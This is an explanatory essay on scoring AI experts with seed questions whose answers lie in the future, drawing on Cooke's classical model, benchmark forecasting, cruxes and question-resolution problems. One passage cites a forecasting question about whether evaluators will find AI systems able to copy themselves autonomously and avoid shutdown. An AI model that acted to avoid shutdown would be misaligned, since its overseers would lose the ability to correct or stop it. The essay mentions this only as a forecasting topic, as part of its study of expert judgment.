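# Prospective seed questions: scoring AI experts on near-term forecasts after an elicitation

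## What seed questions are, and what changes when their answers lie in the future

Expert elicitation is a formal procedure for obtaining probability judgments from experts and combining them. Analysts use it when a decision depends on a quantity that nobody can measure in time, such as the sea-level rise that melting ice sheets will cause or the toxicity of a new substance in humans. The practice developed around nuclear power. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, trace its first standard form to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in 1975 documented how it used expert judgment and opened the process to scientific review. The review exposed wide differences of opinion among the experts. It also left two problems that researchers have worked on since: how to tell whose probabilities to trust, and how to combine many answers into one.

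Researchers have begun to apply the procedure to AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes an approach in which experts estimate how much a language model of a given capability would change each parameter of a risk model. Each expert gives a best guess with a confidence interval, and may revise it after discussing it with the others.

A study's target questions are the ones it is meant to answer, such as how probable an AI catastrophe is by 2100. Nobody can grade an expert's answer to that question before the decision it is meant to inform. To measure how good the expert's probability judgments are, analysts can add seed questions, which some authors call calibration questions. The analysts must either have the true answers to these questions or expect to get them. One seed question could be "What is the highest score that any AI system will have reached on CyberGym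 by the end of next year?" CyberGym is a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) that measures how well language models handle security work.

Such evidence is scarce in AI. At a workshop on AI risk modeling, participants discussed whether language models could stand in for human experts, who are few and expensive to question. The workshop's report, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), describes calibration against ground truth as "a key unresolved challenge". According to the report, human expert groups diverge so much on these topics that even their estimates are an uncertain baseline.

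### The classical model in outline

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the best-known method that uses seed questions. In 1988, he and two co-authors proposed scoring experts against data, and the method has been called the classical model since his 1991 book.

Experts in a classical-model study answer every question, seed or target, by giving their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. Suppose an expert answers 60, 75 and 90 for next year's top score on a benchmark scored from 0 to 100. The expert thinks the top score is equally likely to land above or below 75, and gives it a 5% chance of falling below 60 and a 5% chance of exceeding 90. The expert's 90% range is therefore 60 to 90.

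Analysts then compute two scores. The first, statistical accuracy, measures how well the expert's percentiles fit what happened. Over many seed questions, about one true value in ten should fall outside the expert's 90% range. In Colson and Cooke's example with ten seeds, an expert whose percentiles were sound would have three or more true values fall outside that range with probability 0.07, four or more with probability 0.01, and five or more with probability 0.002. The accuracy score is a probability of this type, from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The full version also counts how many true values fall on each side of the medians.

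If experts were scored only on accuracy, they could do well by giving very wide ranges that contain nearly every true value. A second score therefore measures informativeness, which rises as an expert's distribution becomes more concentrated. For a question about the share of a population exposed to a hazard, a range from 0.05 to 0.10 is more useful than one from 0.03 to 0.90.

The product of the two scores sets the expert's weight in the combined answer. Within one study, informativeness typically varies between experts by a factor of about three, while accuracy varies by several orders of magnitude, so an expert cannot make up for poor accuracy with narrow ranges. Analysts give no weight to experts whose accuracy falls below a cut-off, and they choose the cut-off that gives the combined answer its best score. The cut-off also makes the weights behave, over a large set of questions, like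 a proper scoring rule, a formula under which forecasters expect their best score by reporting what they really believe. Weights that give more influence to experts who scored better on the seed questions are called performance weights, and the alternative, equal weights, counts every expert the same.

A study of the North American Great Lakes estimated what invasive species that arrived by ship had cost the region. Nine experts answered thirteen seed questions and forty-one target questions. Their accuracy scores ranged from 0.45 down to about one in a billion, although all nine had strong credentials. The equal-weights combination scored 0.044 for accuracy, and the performance-weighted combination, which put all of the weight on two experts, scored 0.928. The second score is somewhat inflated because the same thirteen seeds were used both to set the weights and to grade the result. On the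 target questions, the two combinations gave similar medians, but the 90% ranges were on average 34% wider under equal weights. In this case, the weighting mostly changed how much uncertainty the study reported.

Poor scores are common even among established experts. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, collected 49 classical-model studies from after 2006. Only 133 of the 516 experts in them passed a conventional 5% test of statistical accuracy. Reputation is a weak substitute for testing. In research that Colson and Cooke review, experts' ratings of one another tracked years of experience and publication records but not performance. None of the 49 panels dealt with AI, so it remains an assumption that AI experts would show the same spread of scores. The assumption seems reasonable because the spread appeared across panels on subjects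 as different as volcanoes, geopolitics and child health insurance.

### Settled facts and open questions

Short descriptions of the classical model often imply that the analyst already has the answers to the seed questions. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026), for instance, describes seeds as variables whose true values the analyst knows and the experts do not. Cooke and his collaborators have used looser wording that allows for answers that arrive later. Cooke and colleagues write of variables whose true values "are / become known", and Colson and Cooke accept answers that will arrive "during the analysis period". In *Elicitation in the classical model*, Quigley, Colson and colleagues (2018) write that the analyst "knows or will know" the true values.

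Several of the method's teachers prefer seed questions whose answers become known after the elicitation. TU Delft's *Questions of interest and calibration questions*, part of its online course on the method, says the answers should ideally become known soon afterward, though this is not always possible. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, agree on the ideal but call it rarely feasible. They rank seeds by whether they come from the target question's own field or a neighboring one, and by whether they are predictions or "retrodictions" about data that already exist. Predictions from the same field are the most desirable, and retrodictions from a neighboring field are a last resort. The other two combinations fall in between and are the ones analysts mostly use in practice.

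In their example of a good prediction, a panel meets in November 2019 to estimate, among other things, what percentage of European children will be unvaccinated in 2030. For the seed questions, the experts estimate the same percentage for 2015–2018, which will be available only in a World Health Organization report due in December 2019. For the Great Lakes seeds, experts similarly estimated fish landings, angling and wildlife watching for 2006, and US government agencies released the figures in annual reports after the interviews.

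These examples are predictions only in the sense that the figures had not yet been published. When the experts answered, the fish had already been caught, and the children had either had their vaccinations or missed them. A seed question about next year's AI systems is more open, since the systems may not exist yet and no office holds the figure. A seed question is retrospective if the fact it asks about is already settled when the expert answers, and prospective if the event or quantity is still open. Questions about unpublished figures are therefore retrospective, although the analyst has to wait to score them, as with forecasts.

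The difference is easy to see on a single benchmark. Suppose a panel meets in December 2026.

| | Retrospective seed | Prospective seed |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What was the highest CyberGym score published by December 31, 2025? | What will be the highest CyberGym score published by December 31, 2027? |
| What the expert has to judge | How far AI systems had come | How fast they will improve over the coming year |
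| Can the expert look it up? | Yes, unless someone is watching | No |
| Earliest date for a score | The day of the elicitation | January 2028 |

Last year's top score would make a poor seed question, because anyone can find it in a minute. Colson (2016), in *How to conduct a classical model study*, tells analysts to avoid questions that are "google-able". Analysts can look for unfamiliar facts instead. Colson's example, from a study of breastfeeding and cognitive development, is the average vocabulary score among first-born children in a large American survey, which an expert could not easily recall but an analyst could compute. An AI study could do something similar with a laboratory's unpublished test results, if the laboratory agreed to share them. Forecasts avoid the problem because no one can look up the answers yet. Hanea and Nane therefore conclude that experts who answer retrospective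 seeds remotely need a facilitator on the call, whereas a panel whose seeds are all predictive can do without individual interviews. They also point out that experts will recognize some retrospective seeds as tests but may take predictive ones for ordinary questions.

Open questions also make it much harder for the analyst to bias the selection. Someone who writes questions already knowing the answers could, even unintentionally, pick ones that favor a particular expert or school of thought.

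The main reason to prefer forecasts, however, is that they resemble the target questions. The classical model assumes that experts who do well on the seed questions will also do well on the target questions. That assumption is easier to accept when both call for the same kind of thinking, and target questions about AI risk are nearly always about the future. The subject matter can also be similar. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) cites elicitation studies that translate language models' results on security benchmarks into estimates of risk. In such a study, an expert who forecasts next year's benchmark scores is forecasting an input to the risk estimate.

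Seed questions must also resemble the target questions in the form of their answers, which is difficult in AI studies. A benchmark score is continuous, so experts can forecast it with percentiles, but "Will an AI catastrophe occur by 2100?" takes a single probability. Hanea and Nane want seed and target questions in exactly the same format, and they warn against mixing continuous and yes-or-no questions in one study. Cooke proposed a version of the model for yes-or-no events, but it has rarely been used and requires many more seed questions for a reliable score. A study with yes-or-no targets would do better to use seed questions that ask whether any system will pass a stated score by a stated date, and to score the answers with a rule made for probabilities.

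### Four dates

When the answers to seed questions lie in the future, the study design has to account for four dates: when the experts give their judgments, when the seed questions resolve, when the analysts compute the weights, and when the decision that the study serves is made.

Resolution means establishing the true answer under rules fixed in advance, and the horizon is the time between the forecast and the resolution date. The answers to retrospective seeds exist before the elicitation, so the analyst can have weights ready the same day. Prospective seeds resolve afterwards, a month later in the vaccination example and a year or more later for many questions about AI. Official statistics add a further delay, since the number that settles a question may come out long after the event.

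When the analyst can weight the experts depends on how many seed questions are needed. Colson gives at least ten as a rule of thumb, and Hanea and Nane argue for at least fifteen in a typical one-day workshop. An analyst who waits for the full set can't begin weighting until the last question resolves. The analyst can estimate informativeness earlier, because it depends almost entirely on the experts' own percentiles, but this helps little when accuracy accounts for most of the difference between experts' weights.

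The analyst usually cannot move the decision date. Suppose the CyberGym question is the last of a set to resolve, so that weights become available in January 2028. A regulator who must act in the middle of 2027 would have to use equal weights, or weights based on the questions resolved by then. A regulator who reviews the same rules every year could use the scored version at the next review. The target question's date, 2100, does not affect this timetable, since seed questions are needed because nobody can wait that long. The same holds outside AI. According to *Out-of-Sample Validation for Structured Expert Judgment of Asian Carp Establishment* (Cooke, Wittmann and colleagues, 2014), most studies have target variables that nobody can observe on a time scale relevant to the decision.

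An analyst who uses forecasts as seed questions gets a test that more closely resembles the target question, but has to wait for the result. This trade-off worsens as the horizon grows. A five-year forecast is more like a question about 2100 than a one-year forecast is, but it takes five times as long to resolve.

Waiting also leads to attrition, as panel members leave between rounds of questions. Another risk is a common shock, a single development that moves the answers to many seed questions in the same direction. If a new training method raised scores on twelve benchmarks at once, twelve questions about those benchmarks would reflect one surprise rather than twelve. Calleo shows that the classical accuracy score treats such seeds as independent, so an expert with sound probabilities can score very badly because of a single shared anomaly. Retrospective seeds can have the same problem,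 but the analyst can check their answers for a shared cause before asking the questions.

Forecasting tournaments and standing panels have already scored forecasts about AI in this way. Some compare subject experts with superforecasters, people selected for high accuracy in earlier tournaments. So far they can report only short-run accuracy, meaning a forecaster's score on questions that have already resolved, usually within about three years.

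## What a forecast tests, and how far ahead to set the answer date

An expert can remember last year's top CyberGym score without knowing why systems scored as they did. To forecast next year's, the expert has to estimate how fast scores have been rising and judge whether the rise will continue. A new training method could speed it up, a shortage of chips could slow it down, and the benchmark may be so nearly solved that scores have little room to rise. The expert then has to turn these judgments into a range. Because nobody can look up the answer, the width of that range depends on how well the expert knows the limits of their own knowledge.

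Good retrospective questions also demand some of this. Hanea and Nane hold that a seed question should never test memory alone. They want experts to combine several uncertainties, as the target questions require, and an expert does this when estimating an unfamiliar average from a large survey. But that average is already fixed, so the expert doesn't have to judge how something will change, which is most of the difficulty in a question about AI in 2100.

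### When a forecast rewards the wrong skill

Near-term forecasts can be too easy in a different way. Suppose the top score on a benchmark has risen by about two points a month for a year, and a panel forecasts it six months ahead. An expert who adds twelve points to the current score, with a modest margin, will usually do well, because most six-month periods contain no break in the trend. An expert who thinks hard about breaks and widens the range to allow for them will look less informative. But many breaks could occur before 2100, and the answer to the target question may depend mainly on them. For instance, it may depend on how governments respond to far more capable systems, which experts can't predict by extending a trend in benchmark scores.

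This objection is serious when all the questions concern smooth trends. It is weaker against forecasts in general, since retrospective questions do not test judgment about future breaks in a trend either. Analysts can include quantities that have no steady trend. They can also score a mechanical forecast, such as a straight line through the past year's results, alongside the experts, because an expert who cannot beat it has shown only the ability to extend a trend.

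Still, a seed question can reward good judgment about breaks in trends only if some trends break before the answer date. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) want those who monitor AI to "detect discontinuities rather than just extrapolate trends". Six months of steady progress would not show which experts can do that, so the objection is mostly an argument for a later answer date.

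### Predictions and retrodictions

Hanea and Nane rank predictions from the target's own field first because those questions most closely resemble the targets, but they do not cite a study in which the same experts answered both predictions and retrodictions. Such a comparison is hard to assemble from old studies because many never published their questions. They recommend that new studies publish every question and state each seed's type.

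Some evidence suggests that skill at one kind of question does not carry over to another. Colson and Cooke report that experts do no better than non-experts on almanac questions, such as the population of Venice, and that an expert's score on them does not predict performance on questions from the expert's own field. Hanea and Nane cite two studies in which experts' performance at judging single quantities was, if anything, negatively related to their performance at judging the dependence between quantities. These findings favor seeds that closely resemble the targets, but neither comes from comparing questions about the past with questions about the future.

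A direct test would need the answers to the target questions. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) explains that analysts rarely observe those answers, so they set aside some of the seed questions and check whether weights based on the rest predict them well. This can show that skill on some seeds carries over to others in the same study, but not that it carries over to distant targets if all the seeds have short horizons.

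The Great Lakes study, whose seeds resolved only after the interviews, comes closer than most to allowing that to be checked. Its targets included the same quantities as its seeds, but for 2025 instead of 2006. Experts also estimated what the values would have been in both years if ships had never brought invasive species to the lakes. The seeds and targets thus shared their subject, units and format, and the 2025 targets were real forecasts.

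Now that 2025 has passed, anyone with the official figures could check whether the two experts who received all the weight also did better than their seven colleagues on forecasts made almost two decades ahead. The estimates for lakes without invasive species can never be checked. The seed questions about wildlife watching closely matched the targets, but the experts were so unsure how invasive species had affected wildlife watching that the researchers left it out of their estimated total loss of $138 million a year.

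### Three months, one year or three years

The horizon affects how long the wait is, how closely the questions resemble the target, and how many of them produce a useful answer. The table compares three horizons for a panel that meets in December 2026. The fourth row assumes twenty yes-or-no questions about events that each have a 10% chance of happening in any given year.

| | Three months | One year | Three years |
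|---|---|---|---|
| Answers due | March 2027 | December 2027 | December 2029 |
| In time for a decision in mid-2027? | Yes | No | No |
| Successive sets completed by the end of 2029 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Expected "yes" answers among the twenty events | 0.5 | 2 | 5 |
| Likeness to a question about 2100 | Slight: mostly current trends | Moderate: new systems and some breaks | Closest of these, but still about 70 years short |

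Three-month questions suit a regulator with an early deadline, and analysts can repeat them often. But little happens in three months. If almost every event question resolves "no", an expert who answers "very unlikely" throughout will score well without having distinguished likely events from unlikely ones. Benchmark scores often jump when a laboratory releases a new model, so which experts score well can depend on whether the release comes a week before or a week after the resolution date, which is largely luck.

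Over three years, more of the events will have happened and more trends will have broken, but more of the questions will also have failed. Sarma and colleagues observe that leading AI benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that top systems score too close to the maximum for the benchmark to separate them. A three-year question about such a benchmark still resolves, but it mainly rewards experts who expected saturation. Other questions may never resolve. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that has examined historical long-range forecasts, points out that a variable a government agency measures reliably today may not be by the time the forecast comes due. An analyst who needs fifteen answers after three years should therefore start with more than fifteen questions.

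One year looks like the best main horizon for most AI panels. It is long enough for new systems to appear and short enough that most benchmarks will still be informative. A panel with an early deadline can add three-month questions, and a panel that plans to keep meeting can add some three-year ones.

### How accuracy changes over 25 years

Whichever of these horizons is chosen, decades will separate the last seed question from a target in 2100. Some evidence on how accuracy changes over decades comes from world politics. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts in 1988 and 1997 that extended up to 25 years ahead. After the last ones came due in 2022, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored them in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023).

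Thirteen forecasters took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Each group gave the probability that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would become a declared nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether national borders would change through secession, force or negotiation. The researchers classed forecasters as experts on a topic if it had been central to their professional work.

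The main measure was the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The average error rose by about 0.002 for each additional year of horizon on nuclear proliferation and by 0.005 on borders. Going from a 5-year to a 25-year forecast therefore adds about 0.04 on proliferation and 0.10 on borders.

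Expertise helped on only one of the topics, proliferation, where experts averaged 0.034 across the three horizons and non-experts 0.057. At 10 and 25 years, the experts also clearly beat a forecast that always predicted no change and one that always gave the true overall frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance. On borders, experts scored 0.097 and non-experts 0.092, a difference small enough to be chance.

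*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), a reply to commentators, measured how well forecasters distinguished events that happened from events that did not. Its measure is the probability that a randomly chosen event that happened had received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen event that did not, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| | 5 years | 25 years |
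|---|---|---|
| Proliferation, experts | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Proliferation, generalists | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Borders, experts and generalists | 0.86 | 0.75 |

One of the commentators, Treisman, attributes the difference between the topics to "causal regularity", the degree to which the same causes keep producing the same results. A country needs both the technical means and a political motive to build nuclear weapons, and specialists can track these for decades. Borders change in too many ways for one body of knowledge to cover them.

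Accuracy fell faster on the topic where experts had no advantage even in the shorter forecasts. So if AI experts cannot outscore well-informed outsiders on one-year seed questions, we have some reason to doubt that their expertise will help with more distant ones. But a pattern across two topics is weak evidence, and forecasting AI catastrophe may be more like forecasting border changes than nuclear proliferation, since people who worry about it describe many ways it could happen.

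The steadiness of the proliferation experts also rests on very few events. After five years, only one of the 42 questions, the 1997 question about Pakistan, had resolved "yes", and after 25 years only five had. The forecasts were cumulative, so an event that counted at ten years counted again at 25. The answer scale moved in steps of 0.1, and 65% of all answers were zero. The researchers had chosen variables that change slowly to give forecasters a fair chance, whereas AI benchmarks can go from nearly unsolved to nearly solved in a couple of years.

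The most important limitation for seed questions is that these results compare groups. Performance weighting relies on the individuals who score best at short range also scoring best at long range, and a difference between experts and generalists does not show that they do.

### Asking for one quantity at several dates

Analysts can link near-term and long-term forecasts with a ladder design, which asks for the same quantity at several dates. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a monthly survey of 339 experts that used this design for FrontierMath, a benchmark of problems that might take a mathematics PhD student several days each. Each expert gave percentiles for the top score on January 1 of 2026, 2028 and 2031.

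When experts forecast the same quantity for several dates, analysts can score the earliest forecasts first, and a miss there tells them something about the later ones. Suppose an expert's range for 2026 lies entirely below the actual benchmark score. The expert's forecast for 2031 came from the same picture of progress, so analysts have more reason to doubt it than if the expert had missed on an unrelated benchmark. Once the last forecasts resolve, analysts can compare the experts' rankings on the first and last dates to test whether short-range skill persists for that quantity.

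However, asking the same question for several dates does not provide that many independent tests, because an early breakthrough would affect the answers for all of them. Also, if scores run from 0 to 100 and AI systems reach 100 well before the last date, the remaining questions all have the same answer.

Ladders also work for events, and there they allow a check on the day of the elicitation. The probability that an event happens by a given date cannot fall as the date moves further away. If an expert believes that the yearly risk is constant and that the years are independent, the total risk over T years follows from the yearly probability f:

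P(event within T years) = 1 − (1 − f)^T

A 1% yearly risk compounds to 63.4% over a century. Tetlock and colleagues describe two faulty shortcuts: averaging the yearly risks, which gives 1%, and adding them, which gives 100%. An expert who gives 10% for the next five years should give about 41% for the next 25 if they expect the risk to stay constant. A different answer may mean they expect the risk to rise or fall, so the analyst can ask for the reason.

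A ladder of forecasts about AI catastrophe itself would produce almost no early evidence. Someone who puts the risk by 2100 at 20% and someone who puts it at 0.12% would probably both call a catastrophe within the next year very unlikely, so their scores would hardly differ if none occurred. The near-term question therefore has to be about something other than catastrophe.

### Choosing questions that would change minds

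Forecasters use the word "crux" for a question whose answer would change someone's belief about a larger one. To find out how strong a crux is, an analyst asks for three probabilities: that the crux event C will happen, that the ultimate event U will happen if C does, and that U will happen if C does not. Together they imply an overall probability for U:

P(U) = P(C) × P(U given C) + P(not C) × P(U given not C)

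The result can surprise the person who supplied the numbers. In an example from *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* (Molly, 2025), an expert starts at 10% for U and arrives at 13% after thinking through a related event.

The strength of a crux depends on how far each answer would move the belief and on how likely each answer is. An event that would move the belief a long way but almost certainly won't happen has little expected value as a crux. Mutual information is one measure that combines the two factors. It compares the joint probabilities of C and U with what they would be if the events were unrelated, so it is zero when the crux has no bearing on U.

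In an example from the Forecasting Research Institute, a person who puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 25% considers an event with a 20% chance of happening. Their estimate would fall to 6.2% if the event happens and rise to 29.7% if it doesn't. Measured by mutual information, learning whether the event happens provides about 5% as much information as learning for certain whether the catastrophe will occur. A skeptic who starts at 1% might consider an event with the same 20% chance, and move to 3.37% if it happens and 0.41% if it doesn't. For the skeptic, the figure is about 9%.

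*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project the example comes from, an adversarial collaboration in which people who disagree work together to find out why. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 22 participants who held very different views on whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilization. The skeptical group consisted of nine superforecasters and two subject experts. The concerned group consisted of eleven subject experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement.

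Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts, and debated in writing and on video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Both groups proposed and examined possible cruxes, usually ones that would resolve by 2030, and estimated how each answer would change their forecasts for 2100. Those forecasts changed little during the discussion. The skeptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%, and many participants did not attribute their changes to the project's arguments.

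One of the strongest questions was whether METR (then called ARC Evals), which tests AI systems, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous capabilities such as copying itself autonomously and avoiding shutdown. The skeptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said that real demonstrations would move them, so a positive finding would worry them. The concerned group would be reassured by a negative finding, because years of progress would have passed without these capabilities appearing. For the median pair of one skeptic and one concerned participant, the researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap from 22.7 to 21.48 percentage points, a reduction of about 5%.

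That is a small effect for one of the best questions that 22 people could find in eight weeks. The institute notes that a result like this is to be expected, since people who knew of a question that would settle their dispute would probably already disagree less. We also can't simply add up the effects of several cruxes, because the answers are likely to be related and the project did not measure how closely.

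Much of the disagreement was also about what would happen after 2030, which questions resolving that year can't test. Both groups thought AI would very probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. When the question covered the next thousand years and a broader set of severe harms, the groups' median probabilities were much closer, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics.

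A good crux can be a poor seed question, because a seed question can separate experts only if their forecasts differ. Two experts who both give an event a 20% chance receive the same score whatever happens, even if the answer greatly changes what they both believe about 2100. Forecasts about near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities could show who predicts well, even though these topics did not look like strong cruxes in the project. An analyst who wants questions that work as both cruxes and seeds should look for events that the experts consider relevant to the target and to which they assign clearly different probabilities.

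Most of the project's questions will resolve in 2030 and show which group made better short-run forecasts. The institute leaves open how much more anyone should then trust that group's estimate for 2100.

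## Writing questions that can be settled, and settling them

Questions about AI are often harder to resolve than they sound because benchmarks change, companies drop categories from their reports, and a word like "solve" can have several meanings. The analyst therefore has to choose both a source and someone to rule on the answer if that source fails.

### The parts of a resolvable question

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has an example of careful rules in its question about FrontierMath. Murphy and colleagues reproduce the rules that the panel's experts saw.

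| Part | What the FrontierMath question specifies |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Highest percentage of Tier 1–3 problems that any AI model has solved |
| Cut-off dates | January 1 of 2026, 2028 and 2031 |
| Baseline | 19%, the best result as of April 16, 2025 |
| Source | Epoch AI's published scores, which the institute's staff confirm |
| Fallback | A ruling by the institute, with advice from at least three evaluation experts outside the panel |

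The tiers are levels of difficulty. When the institute wrote the question, Epoch AI, the research group that develops the benchmark, was adding a fourth tier of problems that take experts weeks or months. The rules exclude that tier, so forecasters did not have to guess whether it would lower the final score.

The baseline gives all the experts the same starting point, so their scores depend less on who has read the latest results. The highest score to date cannot fall, so the institute also used the baseline to check the forecasts and raised any below 19% to 19%.

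The fallback covers three situations. If Epoch AI changes the original problems, the institute will pay for a test of current models on the April 2025 version. If nobody has reported a score in the year before the cut-off, perhaps because models already solve more than 90% of the problems, the institute will settle the question with its outside experts. If models have been trained on the problems, the institute may adjust or discard the result. This last rule is the weakest because it sets no size for the adjustment, so the institute would have to choose one after seeing the forecasts, which leaves room for bias.

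Many questions also need a second date, the deadline for the source to report. The panel asked what share of scientific publications in 2030 would engage with AI, as measured by a new edition of an existing study. If no new edition appears by January 31, 2031, the institute will repeat the study or pay someone else to.

Precise rules don't help if experts misunderstand the question. The institute had to exclude a question about schoolchildren's use of AI tools in class because forecasters had read it in opposing ways. An analyst can catch some of these misreadings beforehand by giving the draft to a few outsiders, describing several possible outcomes, and asking how the question would resolve under each.

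### How AI questions fail

Several questions went wrong in the 2025 AI Digest survey, in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of that year. Epoch AI reviewed the results with the organizers.

One question asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for AI persuasion from medium to high. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its risk framework, and the organizers annulled the question. That left one fewer question for scoring the experts, and their median forecast of 40% now applies only to a world in which OpenAI kept the category. If the organizers had counted the removal as a "no", an expert who said 10% would have received a Brier score of 0.01 and an expert who said 40% would have received 0.16. Either rule is defensible, but experts need to know which one applies before they answer.

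The maintainers of OSWorld, a benchmark of 361 simple computer tasks, replaced or altered most of the tasks in July, and about a tenth of the tasks depend on live web pages, which can also change. The forecasters started from a score of 24.5% on the old version, but the organizers compared their forecasts with a score on a largely different test. The recorded result was corrected from 66.3% to 72.6% after Epoch AI published its review. The median forecast was 60%, so the correction doubled its error from 6.3 points to 12.6. It also put the result outside the range of an expert who had forecast 50% to 70%.

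RE-Bench consists of seven open-ended machine-learning tasks, scored on a scale where 0 is the starting code's performance and 1 is a human expert baseline. The question resolved at 1.13, very close to the median forecast of 1.1, but the result covered only five of the seven tasks. If the same system had averaged 0.8 on the other two, the full score would have been 1.04; with an average of 1.5, it would have been 1.24. Leaving out those two tasks improves some experts' forecasting scores and worsens others', and nobody can tell whose without running the missing tasks. The result also came from a single model, Gemini 3 Pro, and Epoch AI thinks other leading models might have done better.

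The survey gave a baseline of $4.7 billion for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, but the OpenAI part of that figure dated from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the combined figure at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. An expert who expected revenue to triple would have forecast $14.1 billion from the old baseline and $19.2 billion from the newer one. The answer was $30.4 billion, so the same growth expectation would have produced an error of about $16 billion with the old baseline and $11 billion with the newer one. An outdated baseline shifts the errors of everyone who relies on it in the same direction, much as a common shock does, and the score then partly measures who looked up a newer number.

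The survey's own FrontierMath question had the opposite problem. Its baseline of about 25% came from OpenAI's internal test of o3, but the final answer came from Epoch AI, whose highest score for o3 was 18.7%. An expert who added a year's expected progress to the baseline therefore started about six points too high.

The organizers also updated some baselines several weeks after the survey opened. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of coding ability, the best score rose from 55% to about 72% when OpenAI announced o3, and some early respondents seem to have reasoned from the lower figure. An analyst should either freeze the baseline and close the survey quickly, or record when each expert answered and compare only experts who had the same information.

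When the right answer to a question is still in doubt, analysts can score the experts under each plausible answer and see whether the ranking changes. If it does, someone who hasn't seen the forecasts should choose the answer.

### Questions that the panel answers itself

Some important questions have no outside source to settle them, such as whether AI progress up to 2030 was slow, moderate or rapid. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel described these three scenarios in detail and asked experts to predict what percentage of its panelists would choose each one as the best match in December 2030. On average, experts answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow.

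titotal, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum under that name, showed how easily people can confuse this question with two others:

- How likely is it that progress will be rapid?
- How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice?
- What percentage of the panel will choose "rapid"?

Survey respondents answered the third of these questions. The report originally described it in a footnote as the second and presented the results in the main text as answers to the first. titotal credits another forum user, Yarrow Bouchard, with spotting the mistake.

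The answers can differ a great deal. Take an expert who gives rapid progress a 23% chance, in an example adapted from titotal's. The expert thinks 90% of panelists will choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and that 20% will choose it even if progress is slower. The expected share is then:

0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.36

An expert who believes 23% should therefore answer 36%. This holds because the panel scores such estimates by squared error, so the best answer is the average of the possible outcomes. Under absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, the share the expert considers most likely.

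Few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey. The question is three and a half pages long, nearly all of it about the scenarios, and one superforecaster on the panel later wrote on the forum that they had misread it. So no one can be sure what the 23% represents.

The organizers corrected the report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". They also defended the design, arguing that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, so nobody could score a direct question objectively. Ezra Karger, one of the report's authors, added that asking about colleagues is useful even when an expert is stubborn, because someone who would call progress rapid whatever happened can still predict what the others will say. Karger also argued that the error did not greatly affect the report's main findings, each of which rests on several pieces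 of evidence.

titotal accepted that the rest of the report stood but doubted that a single question could separate an expert's view of AI from their view of the panel. An expert who expects half the panel to choose "rapid" might be unsure about AI, or might think the panelists will answer more or less at random. titotal suggested asking for the direct probability as well, without scoring it, and using the questions about the panel for scores.

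That design seems better for learning what experts believe. But panel-resolved items are still second best as seed questions, because they partly reward skill at predicting colleagues' opinions. The forecasters also vote on the outcome, but with 339 experts, one vote moves the result by only about 0.3 percentage points, so they have little to gain from voting strategically. The answer could still shift if the panel's makeup changes by 2030, in which case the institute's rules provide for recruiting a panel with the original mix of fields.

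### Early-resolution bias

A question about whether something will happen by 2040 can resolve "yes" at any time before the deadline, but "no" only once it passes. If an analyst scores the questions that have resolved before then, the sample contains only events that happened, and experts who expected fast progress will look more accurate than they are.

Suppose a panel forecasts twenty such events, of which ten will happen by 2040. One expert gives each event a 90% chance and another gives each 50%. If four events have happened by 2030 and the analyst scores only those four, the first expert has a Brier score of 0.01 and the second has 0.25, where lower is better. Once all twenty have resolved, the first expert's score is 0.41 and the second's is still 0.25, which reverses the 2030 ranking.

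The same asymmetry affects tests of AI forecasters on old questions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) examined a dataset of questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. One was "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?", which could have resolved in that window only if the answer was "yes". At least 3.8% of the questions in that dataset had resolved early, and in another dataset at least 10% were trivial to answer for anyone who knew they had already resolved. Experts answering prospective seeds can't exploit this because they don't know which questions will resolve early, but the analyst's sample is skewed in the same way.

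The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven famous mathematics problems. The median expert gave 60% for 2040. A quarter gave more than 81%, and another quarter less than 30%.

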